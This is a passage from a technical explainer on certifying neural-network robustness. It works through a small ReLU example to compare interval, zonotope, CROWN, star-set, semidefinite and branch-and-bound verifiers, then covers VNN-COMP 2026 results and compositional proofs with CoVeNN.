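In the running example, a1 and a2 both have positive weights, so these steps give the earlier bound y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, which proves y ≤ 3.5 but not y ≤ 2.5. The same calculation can be read forwards from the inputs as a chain of layer constraints. The first constraints are z1 + z2 ≤ 2, with z1 and z2 each between −2 and 2. These imply a1 + a2 ≤ 3, which in turn implies y ≤ 3.

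A better search over the same triangles wouldn't prove y ≤ 2.5 either. At the input (1, 0), z1 and z2 both equal 1, and each triangle allows its ReLU to output 1.5, for a total of 3. To prove this bound, a verifier has to split the problem into cases or relax the two ReLUs together.

The sign rule in step 2 is essential for soundness. For example, the true maximum of a1 − a2 is 2, which occurs at the input (1, 1). The weight of a2 is negative, so we use its lower line. With α = 0, this gives a1 − a2 ≤ z1/2 + 1 = (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which matches the true maximum. If we used the upper line for a2 instead, we would get a1 − a2 ≤ (z1 − z2)/2 = x2 ≤ 1, which is false.

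Backward substitution removes the wrapping effect. For ten rotations, it combines the ten linear layers into one formula before computing any ranges. The first coordinate becomes −x2, so its limits are −1 and 1. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with the first layer of the running example, where z1 + z2 is always 2·x1. CROWN therefore finds the sum's exact range of −2 to 2, while interval bounds give −4 to 4. In a ReLU network, the remaining errors come from the relaxed ReLUs.

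The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier needs these limits for every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. It can get them by treating each hidden neuron as if it were the output, starting with the first layer. Some verifiers use interval bounds for this step to save time, but looser limits make the triangles larger and the output bounds looser.

### Choosing the lower slopes

The upper limit y ≤ 3 didn't use the lower lines, but the lower limit depends on them. If both neurons use the same slope α, then

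y ≥ α·(z1 + z2) = 2α·x1 ≥ −2α.

The lower limit is 0 for α = 0, −1 for α = ½ and −2 for α = 1. Fast-Lin, a predecessor of CROWN, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. In the running example this means α = ½, which gives −1 ≤ y ≤ 3, the same result as the zonotope.

Zhang and colleagues instead choose α = 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and α = 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. They tested both methods by searching for the largest pixel change that each could prove harmless. On a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons that classifies small colour photographs, this change averaged 0.00134 with Fast-Lin and 0.00169 with their method, a 26% improvement. Average computing time rose from about 9 to 17 seconds.

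But the area between the line and the ReLU is only a rough guide to the quality of the final bound, because the best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron. In the running example, the area is 2 for every slope from 0 to 1, so all these slopes tie under the rule. The tie-break selects α = 1, which gives the worst lower limit, −2.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore search for good slopes by gradient ascent. The resulting method is usually called α-CROWN. It works as follows:

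1. Start with slopes from a simple rule and compute the lower limit by backward substitution.
2. Calculate the gradient, which tells how the limit would change if each slope changed slightly.
3. Move the slopes in the direction that raises the limit. If a slope leaves the range from 0 to 1, set it to the nearest end of that range.
4. Recompute the limit and repeat.

In the running example, with a common slope α, the lower limit is −2α and its gradient is −2. If α starts at 1 and the step size is 0.25, the first step changes α to 0.5 and the limit to −1. The second changes α to 0 and the limit to 0, the true minimum. In a real network, each unstable neuron has its own slope. To improve an upper limit, the verifier adjusts the slopes to lower it.

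Every slope α from 0 to 1 gives a sound lower bound on the ReLU. If z is positive, α·z is at most z, and if z is negative, α·z is at most 0. In both cases, that limit is the ReLU's output. The bound therefore remains valid even if the search stops early or settles on poor slopes. A checker can recompute the bound from the final slopes without repeating the search.

Verifiers can also compute bounds by linear programming, which finds the exact largest or smallest value of a linear formula subject to linear inequalities, such as the three edges of every triangle. If the limits on all hidden neurons are fixed, the best slopes give the same output bound as the linear program. But Xu and colleagues show that α-CROWN can give a tighter bound, because changing the slopes also tightens the limits on later hidden neurons. Suppose a further neuron computed ReLU(y + 1). With α = 1, the limits on its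 pre-activation would be −1 and 4, so the verifier would have to relax it. With α = 0, the limits would be 1 and 4, so the neuron would always be active and need no relaxation. Linear programming can't adjust the limits this way, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. α-CROWN can also be 10 to 100 times faster than linear programming, since it runs well on GPUs.

### Star sets

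A star set is like a zonotope with extra linear inequalities on its symbols. Verifiers can use these inequalities to represent the whole triangle around an unstable ReLU, including both lower edges, so they don't need to choose a slope. For the first ReLU in the running example, the verifier adds a new variable a1 with the constraints a1 ≥ 0, a1 ≥ z1 and a1 ≤ z1/2 + 1. After doing the same for the second ReLU, it solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest y, which gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 3.

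Star sets can also be exact. At each unstable ReLU, the verifier splits the set into a part where z ≥ 0 and a part where z ≤ 0, and applies the correct linear formula to each. The running example produces four star sets, one for each row of the table of cases, and together they give the true range of 0 to 2. In larger networks, the number of sets can double with each unstable neuron.

### Time and memory

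For a network with m layers of n neurons, a single run takes roughly m·n² multiplications. Interval bounds take about as much computation as two runs. Zhang and colleagues give the amount of computation for CROWN as proportional to m²·n³, because it bounds every neuron in every layer and each calculation goes back through all earlier layers. Ignoring constant factors, this is m·n times as much as a single run, or about 300 times for an ACAS Xu network. In 2018, CROWN could bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

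Zonotopes require more computation when more ReLUs are unstable, since each unstable ReLU adds a symbol that all later layers must process. If most are unstable, the computation also grows as m²·n³.

| Method | Limits on y (true range 0 to 2) | What the verifier stores | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0 to 4 | two numbers per neuron | proportional to m·n² |
| Zonotopes | −1 to 3 | a centre and a coefficient for each symbol, per neuron | up to m²·n³ |
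| Linear bounds, best slopes | 0 to 3 | two lines per ReLU, and matrices of coefficients during substitution | m²·n³ for each choice of slopes |
| Star sets with triangles | 0 to 3 | a zonotope plus linear inequalities | up to two linear programs per neuron |
| Exact star sets | 0 to 2 | the same, for every case | can double with each unstable ReLU |

Solving linear programs for every neuron gives the tightest limits possible when each ReLU is relaxed to its own triangle, but Roth notes that large networks can require millions of these programs. Verifiers often compute the limits on hidden neurons with a faster method and use linear programming only for the output.

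Memory can limit a verifier more than time does. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. The first weight matrix takes about 4 gigabytes, but CROWN used almost 27 gigabytes at its peak when bounding a batch of 2,048 inputs. α-CROWN also has to store its slopes. When a verifier divides a problem into thousands of cases, it keeps separate slopes for every neuron in every case. For one digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 gigabytes.

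### Sigmoid, products and softmax

Linear bounds work for any operation that a verifier can enclose between linear functions. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is an S-shaped curve that bends upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z. Zhang and colleagues use three rules:

- If l ≥ 0, the upper line is any tangent to the curve between l and u, and the lower line connects the curve's two end points.
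- If u ≤ 0, the roles are reversed: the upper line connects the end points and the lower line is a tangent.
- If l is negative and u is positive, the upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve at some positive z. The lower line starts at the right end point and touches the curve at some negative z. If a touching point would fall outside the range, the verifier uses the line between the end points instead.

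For z between 0 and 2, the tangent at z = 1 gives σ(z) ≤ 0.535 + 0.197·z, and the line between the end points gives σ(z) ≥ 0.5 + 0.19·z. (Both are rounded so that the bounds still hold.) The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) has the same shape and follows the same rules. CROWN took only about 20% longer on networks with these functions than on ReLU networks. DeepZ also has rules for both functions, as *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) notes.

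Products of two neurons need a different rule, because the result depends on both values at once. Suppose p lies between lp and up, and q lies between lq and uq. Then (p − lp)·(q − lq) can't be negative, since both factors are at least 0. Multiplying out gives a linear lower bound:

p·q ≥ lq·p + lp·q − lp·lq

In the same way, (up − p)·(q − lq) ≥ 0 gives a linear upper bound:

p·q ≤ lq·p + up·q − up·lq

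Swapping p and q gives a second upper bound, and any average of the two is also valid.

In the running example, a1 and a2 lie between 0 and 2, so the two upper bounds on a1·a2 are 2·a1 and 2·a2. The product is therefore at most their average, a1 + a2, which we already know is at most 3. Interval bounds give 4. The true maximum is only 1, because a1·a2 = (x1 + x2)·(x1 − x2) = x1² − x2² when both ReLUs are active.

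Softmax turns a list of scores s1, s2, … into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A verifier can usually leave out softmax at the end of a classifier, because it never changes which class has the highest score. It can't leave softmax out of the attention layers in transformers, the networks behind language models. In George and colleagues' definition, attention multiplies two sets of values to get scores, applies softmax, and multiplies the result by a third set. All three sets usually depend on the same input.

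Interval bounds for softmax are simple because each output rises with its own score and falls as the other scores rise. An output's lower limit therefore comes from its own lowest score and the highest values of the others. For linear bounds, one approach is to break softmax into an exponential, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. The exponential and the reciprocal (for positive numbers) both curve upwards, so a tangent bounds each from below and a line between the end points bounds it from above. However, a tangent to the exponential can fall below zero, and the reciprocal's bounds fail if the lower limit on the sum isn't positive. The verifier can avoid this by taking the tangent at a point d < l + 1, where l is the lowest input to the exponential, which keeps the tangent positive over the whole range.

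Each step adds error, and the errors can accumulate when a formula combines many functions. One remedy is to divide the input set into smaller boxes, where the lines fit the curves more closely. For a smooth curve, halving the range cuts the gap between the tangent and the line through the end points to about a quarter. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN divides the input set for formulas that combine neural networks with other nonlinear functions. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU.

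### Methods in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues publish a description of each tool that entered VNN-COMP 2026. At least eleven of the thirteen use one or more of the methods above. The exceptions are SobolBox, which relies on sampling, and possibly ACT, whose description mentions abstract bounds but doesn't specify their form. The table lists the other eleven by final score, with the number of properties each reported as proved in the main track.

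| Place | Tool | Main methods for layer constraints | Reported as proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with optimised slopes | 1,982 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | zonotopes, star sets, linear bounds with optimised slopes | 1,947 |
| 3 | PyRAT | several kinds of zonotope | 1,586 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | linear bounds, linear programs | 1,639 |
| 5 | NNV | star sets, with zonotopes as a first filter | 1,028 |
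| 6 | CORA | zonotopes | 878 |
| 7 | Bright | linear bounds with optimised slopes | 1,026 |
| 8 | n2v | star sets, zonotopes, interval bounds | 632 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | linear bounds, first with fixed and then with optimised slopes | 544 |
| 11 | nnenum | star sets | 683 |
| 13 | Agate | interval bounds | 254 |

The counts are a poor measure of the methods because the tools entered different numbers of benchmarks, ran on different hardware and split problems into cases differently. NNV and n2v also include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so some of their results may not be proofs.

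The comparison between SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN is more informative because both compute linear bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. SuperSimple used linear bounds alone, without splitting any problem, and proved 544 properties, about 27% as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN. Case-splitting doesn't account for the whole difference, because α,β-CROWN also had a GPU and several ways to tighten its bounds.

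## What is lost by relaxing neurons separately, and how is it recovered?

A verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately loses information about which values can occur together, so even the best linear program with one triangle per neuron gives y ≤ 3 instead of y ≤ 2 in the running example. At the input (1, 0), the program allows both ReLUs to output 1.5.

The value 1.5 arises because each neuron's triangle contains every weighted average of points on the ReLU's graph. The point z1 = 1, a1 = 1.5 is three quarters of (2, 2) plus one quarter of (−2, 0). But z1 equals 2 only at the input (1, 1) and −2 only at (−1, −1), and averaging these two inputs with the same weights gives (0.5, 0.5). For the second neuron, the corresponding average is (0.5, −0.5). The linear program doesn't require these two averages to equal each other or the input (1, 0).

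A verifier can recover the lost precision by adding constraints that link neurons to each other or to their inputs. It can also split the problem into cases so that fewer ReLUs need relaxing.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that a large group of fast verifiers with quite different derivations share one limit on how tight their bounds can be. They defined the optimal layer-wise relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear function with the smallest convex region that contains its graph between the neuron's lower and upper limits. For a ReLU, this region is the triangle. Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly all use looser regions, so none of them can give a tighter bound than a linear program with full triangles. Other verifiers work with the dual problem, in which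 every permitted choice of multipliers for the constraints gives a valid bound. Salman and colleagues proved that for ReLU, sigmoid and other common functions, the best dual bound equals the best bound from the relaxation. They called this shared limit the convex relaxation barrier.

α-CROWN, which came out a year later, has the same limit. It can beat a linear program whose limits on hidden neurons are fixed, but not one that also computes those limits with the best triangles.

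To measure the barrier, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs exactly, including those for the limits on every hidden neuron. This took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table shows some results for handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each percentage is a share of test images that the network misclassifies, or can be made to misclassify, when each pixel may change by up to ε. The exact solver had an hour per problem and often ran out of time, so some of its results are ranges.

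| Training | ε | Errors an attack found | True share, from the exact solver | Upper limit from the best linear program | Upper limit from a fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| against attacks | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| against attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| to suit the fast method | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

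The second row is the clearest evidence of a barrier. The true share is at most 5.78%, but the best linear program could not get below 10.04%, so at least 4% of the images were robust but could not be certified by any method in the group. The gap is much smaller in the last row because the training had favoured networks on which the relaxation is tight.

In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest pixel change that each method could prove harmless on ten images of digits. For networks trained normally or against attacks, the largest change that the best linear program could prove harmless was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest harmful change that an attack found. Some of that gap may be due to the attack missing smaller harmful changes.

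The barrier applies only to methods that relax each nonlinear function separately and bound each of its inputs separately. Salman and colleagues suggested joint constraints and case-splitting as ways around it.

### Bounding a neuron by its inputs

One way past the barrier still handles one neuron at a time. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, bound each ReLU's output in terms of all the neuron's inputs, where the triangle uses only their weighted sum. In the running example,

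- a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative
- a2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, for the same reasons.

Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, the true maximum. At the input (1, 0), these constraints limit a1 and a2 to 1 each.

Both inequalities are instances of a general formula. Take a neuron a = ReLU(w·x + b) whose pre-activation can have either sign, and suppose each input xi has its own lower and upper limit. Let pi be the limit at which wi·xi is smallest, and qi the other limit. For a set I of inputs, let s(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their p values and all others are at their q values. Then

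a ≤ (sum over i in I of wi·(xi − pi)) + s(I)·(xh − ph)/(qh − ph)

for every set I and further input h such that s(I) is at least 0 but becomes negative when h joins the set. (Inputs with zero weight don't count.) For a1, taking I = {x2} and h = x1 gives s(I) = −1 + 1 = 0, which leaves a1 ≤ x2 + 1. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues proved that these inequalities, together with a ≥ 0, a ≥ w·x + b and the limits on the inputs, describe the smallest convex region that contains the neuron's behaviour.

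The number of inequalities can grow exponentially. There are two for a neuron with two inputs, but there can be 1,260 for ten inputs and about 1.8 million for twenty. Fortunately, a verifier needs only the inequality that its current solution violates most, and it can find this one in time proportional to the number of inputs. FastC2V, one of the two algorithms in the paper, uses this as follows:

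1. Compute a bound by backward substitution, and note the input at which the final formula reaches it.
2. Starting from this input, use the same linear bounds to assign a value to every hidden neuron.
3. For each neuron, look for the inequality that these values violate most, and use it as the new upper bound on that neuron.
4. Repeat a few times.

In their experiments, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found that FastC2V verified more than the best possible method based on triangles.

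The formula assumes that a neuron's inputs can take any combination of values within their limits. That is true in the first layer if the input set is a box. In later layers the inputs are outputs of other neurons, so the method again includes some combinations that can't occur.

### Relaxing several neurons together

The hand-made certificate for the running example used a joint constraint: |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, and hence a1 + a2 ≤ 2. A method called k-ReLU, the main subject of Roth's primer, finds such constraints automatically for groups of up to k unstable neurons. For the pair in the running example, the calculation goes like this:

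1. Use backward substitution to bound z1 + z2, z1 − z2, −z1 + z2 and −z1 − z2. Each is at most 2.
2. Consider the four combinations of signs. If both pre-activations are positive, a1 + a2 = z1 + z2 ≤ 2. If only one is positive, a1 + a2 equals that one, which is at most 2. If neither is, the sum is 0.
3. Since a1 + a2 ≤ 2 holds in all four combinations, add it to the linear program.

The splitting in step 2 takes little computation because it involves only two neurons and not the rest of the network. But a group of k neurons has 2ᵏ sign combinations, and a layer of 250 neurons has 31,125 pairs, so a verifier has to choose which groups to relax jointly.

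### The limits of joint relaxations

With unlimited computing power, a verifier could relax all the neurons in a layer together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that even this does not always give exact bounds. Their proofs, which they also formalised in the proof language Lean, rest on these assumptions:

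- The network is a finite ReLU network, and each linear step and each ReLU step counts as a separate layer.
- The input set is a convex polytope, such as a box, with more than one point.
- The relaxation consists of linear constraints, each of which involves only two adjacent layers.
- For every pair of adjacent layers, the constraints are as tight as possible. They describe the convex hull of all input–output pairs of that step, over every input that the earlier constraints allow. (The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it.)
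- The verifier solves the resulting linear program exactly and reports its optimum as the bound.

Mao and colleagues call this relaxation P1. They show that for every such input set and every number T, there is a network for which P1's lower bound is wrong by at least T, and another for which its upper bound is wrong by at least T.

P1 is exact on the running example, because the reachable pairs (a1, a2) fill a triangle, which is already convex. A small change to the network makes P1 inexact. Let c1 = ReLU(z1 − 1) and c2 = ReLU(z2 − 1), and let the output be the smaller of the two, which later layers can compute as c1 − ReLU(c1 − c2). Since z1 + z2 ≤ 2, c1 and c2 are never both positive, so the output is always 0. The reachable pairs (c1, c2) form two line segments, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Any convex set that contains both segments also contains (0.5, 0.5), where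 the output would be 0.5. Constraints on later layers can't remove this point, so P1's upper bound is too high by at least 0.5, or by at least 500 if the last layer multiplies the output by 1,000.

Relaxations whose constraints span more layers are still not always exact. Mao and colleagues show this for relaxations that take the exact convex hull over any fixed fraction of a network's layers, such as 99%. They take an example like the one above and insert layers that pass their values on unchanged, until its two halves are too far apart for any constraint to span both. Only the hull over all the layers is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem. The result extends to sigmoid and tanh networks.

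They also show that for every ReLU network and input polytope, there is an equivalent network on which P1 is exact. Their construction adds ReLUs that clip the output to its true range, so it isn't a practical method, because the verifier would have to know that range already. But it shows that P1 can be exact for functions where separate triangles can't. Earlier work had shown that no ReLU network for the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 has exact bounds under separate triangles. If we write this function as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), triangles give an upper bound of 1.5. The true maximum is 1, which follows from ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, an inequality of the type that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use.

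Rewriting a network can also make verification harder. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark called Relusplitter, which turns stable ReLUs into unstable ones without changing the function the network computes. The quality of a bound therefore depends on both the function and how the network represents it.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Another type of joint relaxation uses products of neurons. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, illustrated it with the same two-neuron network as the running example. They replace a = ReLU(z) with three conditions:

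a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a·(a − z) = 0.

The equation forces a to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. The verifier treats each product as a separate unknown and collects them all in a matrix. In a real run of the network, this matrix is a single column of values multiplied by its own transpose. The relaxation drops this condition and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which makes the problem convex.

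This is equivalent to letting the neurons take random values and requiring the conditions to hold on average. Writing E for the average, we can work out the bound for the running example by hand:

1. The equation E[a²] = E[a·z] implies E[(a − z/2)²] = E[z²]/4. It follows that E[a] ≤ (E[z] + √E[z²])/2 for each neuron.
2. Adding the two neurons and using z1 + z2 = 2·x1 gives E[y] ≤ E[x1] + (√E[z1²] + √E[z2²])/2.
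3. Since z1² + z2² = 2·x1² + 2·x2², the averages E[z1²] and E[z2²] add up to at most 4. Their square roots therefore add up to at most 2√2.
4. E[x1] is at most 1, so y ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

This proves y ≤ 2.5 without any case-splitting. The improvement over the triangles comes from step 3, which limits z1 and z2 jointly.

Raghunathan and colleagues also tested the method on digit classifiers with ε = 0.1. On one network with a single hidden layer, the triangle relaxation failed to prove robustness for 97% of 1,000 test images, while the semidefinite relaxation failed for only 20%. An attack succeeded on 15%, so the semidefinite relaxation left about 5% undecided. On a network trained in a way that favoured the triangle relaxation, the triangle relaxation failed for 22% and the semidefinite relaxation for 20%. The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 minutes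 for the linear program.

A recent refinement, the doubly non-negative relaxation, writes the problem in terms of non-negative quantities and requires all their products to be non-negative. This excludes the solution that gives 2.41, in which the average of (a1 − z1)·(a2 − z2) is about −0.21. That average cannot be negative in a real network because neither factor can be negative. The bound for the running example then falls below 2.41.

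Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, tested this relaxation on small networks with random weights, and it gave the exact answer in all but two cases. They leave open whether this will hold for larger, trained networks. Standard solvers are slow, and one ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons, so the researchers use a faster method that searches over far fewer variables. This search can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so the maximum it reports could be lower than the real one and fail as an upper bound. The result counts as a proof only after a second calculation confirms that no better solution exists, and for now this calculation is itself a semidefinite program as large as the original.

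According to *SDP-CROWN* (2025), the computation needed by earlier semidefinite methods grows roughly with the cube of the problem size, which makes them impractical even for medium-sized networks. Most of the leading verifiers instead combine fast linear bounds with case-splitting.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound computes a bound for the whole problem, splits the problem if the bound is too weak, and repeats this for each part. To prove y ≤ 2.5 in the running example, a verifier could proceed as follows:

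1. **No split.** The triangles give y ≤ 3, which is too weak. Split on the sign of z1.
2. **z1 ≤ 0.** Now a1 = 0, and a2 is at most 2, so y ≤ 2. This case is finished, although the second ReLU is still unstable.
3. **z1 ≥ 0.** Now a1 = z1, but the triangle for a2 still allows y = 3 at the input (1, 1), where z2 = 0 and a2 can be 1. Split on the sign of z2.
4. **z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0.** Both ReLUs are active, so y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2.
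5. **z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0.** Only the first ReLU is active, so y = z1 ≤ 2.

The three finished cases cover every input, so the property holds. Checking every combination of signs would have taken four cases. In a large network, finishing cases early can avoid a huge number of checks.

Verifiers can also split the input ranges. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT does this on small networks and splits ReLUs on larger ones.

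Tighter relaxations reduce the need for splitting. Mao and colleagues proved that P1 never needs more cases than single-neuron relaxations to compute exact bounds. In the running example, P1 needs one case and triangles need four. The comparison assumes that a verifier with triangles keeps splitting until every ReLU is stable. If it only has to prove a property such as y ≤ 2.5, it can stop sooner, as in the three-case proof above.

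### Using the split conditions

The three-case proof used each split only to replace a ReLU with its exact formula. But a split also restricts the inputs, and ordinary backward substitution ignores this restriction. Suppose we want a lower bound on y when z1 and z2 are both at least 0. Backward substitution gives y = 2·x1 and then takes the minimum over the whole square, which is −2. But x1 can't be negative in this case, because 2·x1 = z1 + z2.

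*Beta-CROWN* (2021) includes such conditions by means of multipliers. For a split z ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts β·z from the quantity it wants to bound, where β is any number that is at least 0. Within this case β·z is never negative, so the subtraction can only lower the quantity, and a lower limit on the result is also a lower limit on the original. For a split z ≤ 0, the verifier adds β·z instead. With the same β for both neurons, the example becomes

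y ≥ 2·x1 − β·(z1 + z2) = (2 − 2β)·x1 ≥ −|2 − 2β|.

| β | Lower limit on y |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 |

All four limits are valid, and β = 1 gives the best one. The verifier can therefore search for good multipliers by gradient ascent without risking soundness, as α-CROWN does with slopes. It doesn't need a linear programming solver, so it can process many cases at once on a GPU. The name α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes (α) and multipliers (β).

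Multipliers also work for cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. In the running example, a1 + a2 ≤ 2 is a cutting plane because it removes the point a1 = a2 = 1.5. To find an upper limit on y, the verifier can add β·(2 − a1 − a2) to it, because this term is never negative. With β = 1, the sum is 2, so y ≤ 2. Ladner and colleagues list two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, among the components of α,β-CROWN.

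A newer component, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), uses linear constraints to shrink the problem itself. It cuts away parts of the input set that the verifier has already dealt with or that lie outside the current case, and it tightens the limits on hidden neurons. The running example shows how effective this can be:

1. Backward substitution gives y ≤ x1 + 2. A violation of y ≤ 2.5 would therefore need x1 > 0.5, so the verifier can discard all inputs with x1 ≤ 0.5.
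2. On the remaining inputs, z1 and z2 lie between −0.5 and 2, where they previously went down to −2. The upper line for each ReLU becomes a ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4.
3. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

This proves y ≤ 2.5 without splitting any ReLU. Clipping also helps after a split. If z1 ≤ 0 and x1 ≥ 0.5, then x2 ≤ −0.5 and z2 ≥ 1, so the second ReLU is always active.

### With and without splitting in 2026

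Results from VNN-COMP 2026 give a rough idea of how much these techniques add. The table compares SuperSimple, which uses none of them, with α,β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, β multipliers and cutting planes.

| | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Properties proved | 544 | 1,982 |
| Properties refuted | 1,007 | 1,182 |
| Benchmarks counted | 17 | 24 |
| Processor cores (virtual) | 64 | 32 |
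| Memory | 256 GB | 128 GB |
| GPU | none | one, with 24 GB |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN and was much further behind on proofs. We would expect this if weak bounds were its main problem, since finding a counterexample doesn't require bounds. But the gap in proofs overstates the effect of α,β-CROWN's stronger bounds and splitting. Seven of the benchmarks count only for α,β-CROWN, and without a GPU, SuperSimple may have run out of time on large networks that it could otherwise have handled.

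The ACAS Xu results (54 proofs for SuperSimple and 139 for the best tools) are a fairer comparison, because hardware should matter less for such small networks. More time would probably not have helped SuperSimple much either, since it stops when its slope search ends.

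## How can a large network be proved block by block?

A verifier can split a large network into blocks, prove a statement about each block separately, and combine these statements into a proof for the whole network. The main purpose is to save memory. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN keep the network's weights and the matrices for linear bounds on a GPU, and if these don't fit, the verifier stops without an answer, even if the property is easy to prove. A verifier that handles one block at a time needs only enough memory for the block that uses the most.

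### Contracts and their form

The statement about each block is a contract. It says that if the values entering block N satisfy an assumption A, then the values leaving it satisfy a guarantee G, which we can write as ⟨A, N, G⟩. Two contracts combine if the guarantee of one is the assumption of the next:

⟨A, N1, I⟩ and ⟨I, N2, G⟩ together imply ⟨A, N1 followed by N2, G⟩.

This is the chain theorem with blocks in place of single layers. Researchers have used such assume-guarantee reasoning on other complex systems for more than forty years. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes it for systems that combine neural networks with other parts, and describes finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge. The condition I must be weak enough that N1's outputs always satisfy it, and strong enough to prove the required property of N2's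 outputs.

Suppose we cut the running example just after its ReLUs. The first block computes a1 and a2 from the inputs, and the second adds them to get y.

| Condition at the cut | Does the first block guarantee it? | What the second block can prove |
|---|---|---|
| a1 and a2 each between 0 and 2 | yes | y ≤ 4 |
| a1 + a2 ≤ 3 | yes | y ≤ 3, and so y ≤ 3.5 |
| a1 + a2 ≤ 2 | yes | y ≤ 2, and so y ≤ 2.5 |
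| a1 and a2 each at most 1.25 | no, because a1 = 2 at (1, 1) | y ≤ 2.5 |

The first row gives the tightest possible box, so more computing time can't improve it. The box includes the point a1 = a2 = 2, where y is 4. With a box contract, backward substitution stops at the cut, so it can't use the fact that z1 + z2 = 2·x1, as it would if it continued to the inputs.

A contract such as a1 + a2 ≤ 3 keeps part of the relationship between a1 and a2, but it requires choosing which sums to bound. The choice is obvious here because the second block uses only one sum. In a real network, each neuron after the cut uses a different weighted sum, and a cut through 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs to consider. A box needs only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, and existing verifiers accept boxes as input sets.

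The position of the cut also matters. If only one value crosses it, the tightest interval is exact, because a neuron in a continuous network takes every value between its minimum and maximum as the input ranges over a box. When many values cross the cut, bounding each one separately can discard many relationships between them.

### How CoVeNN finds contracts

CoVeNN, which Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) present in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, uses box contracts and relies on an existing verifier to prove them. It works as follows:

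1. **Choose the cuts.** CoVeNN prefers cuts that fall between layers, that few values cross, and that come late in the network. It also makes each block as large as the verifier can handle, so that it needs fewer cuts.
2. **Compute coarse boxes.** The verifier bounds the outputs of the first block. The resulting box is the input set for the second block, and so on.
3. **Check the final block.** If the coarse boxes already imply the property, CoVeNN stops.
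4. **Sample.** Otherwise, it returns to the first block and uses gradients to search for the smallest and largest value of each output neuron. The sampled range is usually too narrow to be a valid bound.
5. **Interpolate.** CoVeNN picks a candidate bound between the sampled and the coarse one. For an upper limit, this is candidate = sampled + F·(coarse − sampled), where F is a fixed fraction such as 1/3. It does this only for the neurons with the widest ranges.
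6. **Verify and loosen.** The verifier tries to prove each candidate. If it falls short, CoVeNN loosens the candidate by the shortfall.
7. **Continue.** CoVeNN repeats steps 4 to 6 for each later block except the last, then checks the final block again. If that fails, it starts another round, up to a limit of four in the experiments.

To illustrate steps 4 to 6, we use the whole running example as the first block and add a second block that computes w = ReLU(y − 3). We want to prove w ≤ 0.5. Interval bounds give y ≤ 4 and therefore w ≤ 1, which is too weak. Sampling finds no y above 2, so with F = 1/3 the candidate is y ≤ 2.67. A verifier that uses linear bounds without case-splitting can prove only y ≤ 3, which is 0.33 above the candidate. CoVeNN therefore records y ≤ 3, which gives w = 0 and proves the property.

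Every bound that CoVeNN records comes from the verifier, so the final proof is sound if the verifier is. CoVeNN never refutes a property, because an intermediate box can contain points that no input reaches, and a violation may start from one of them.

### Results on large networks

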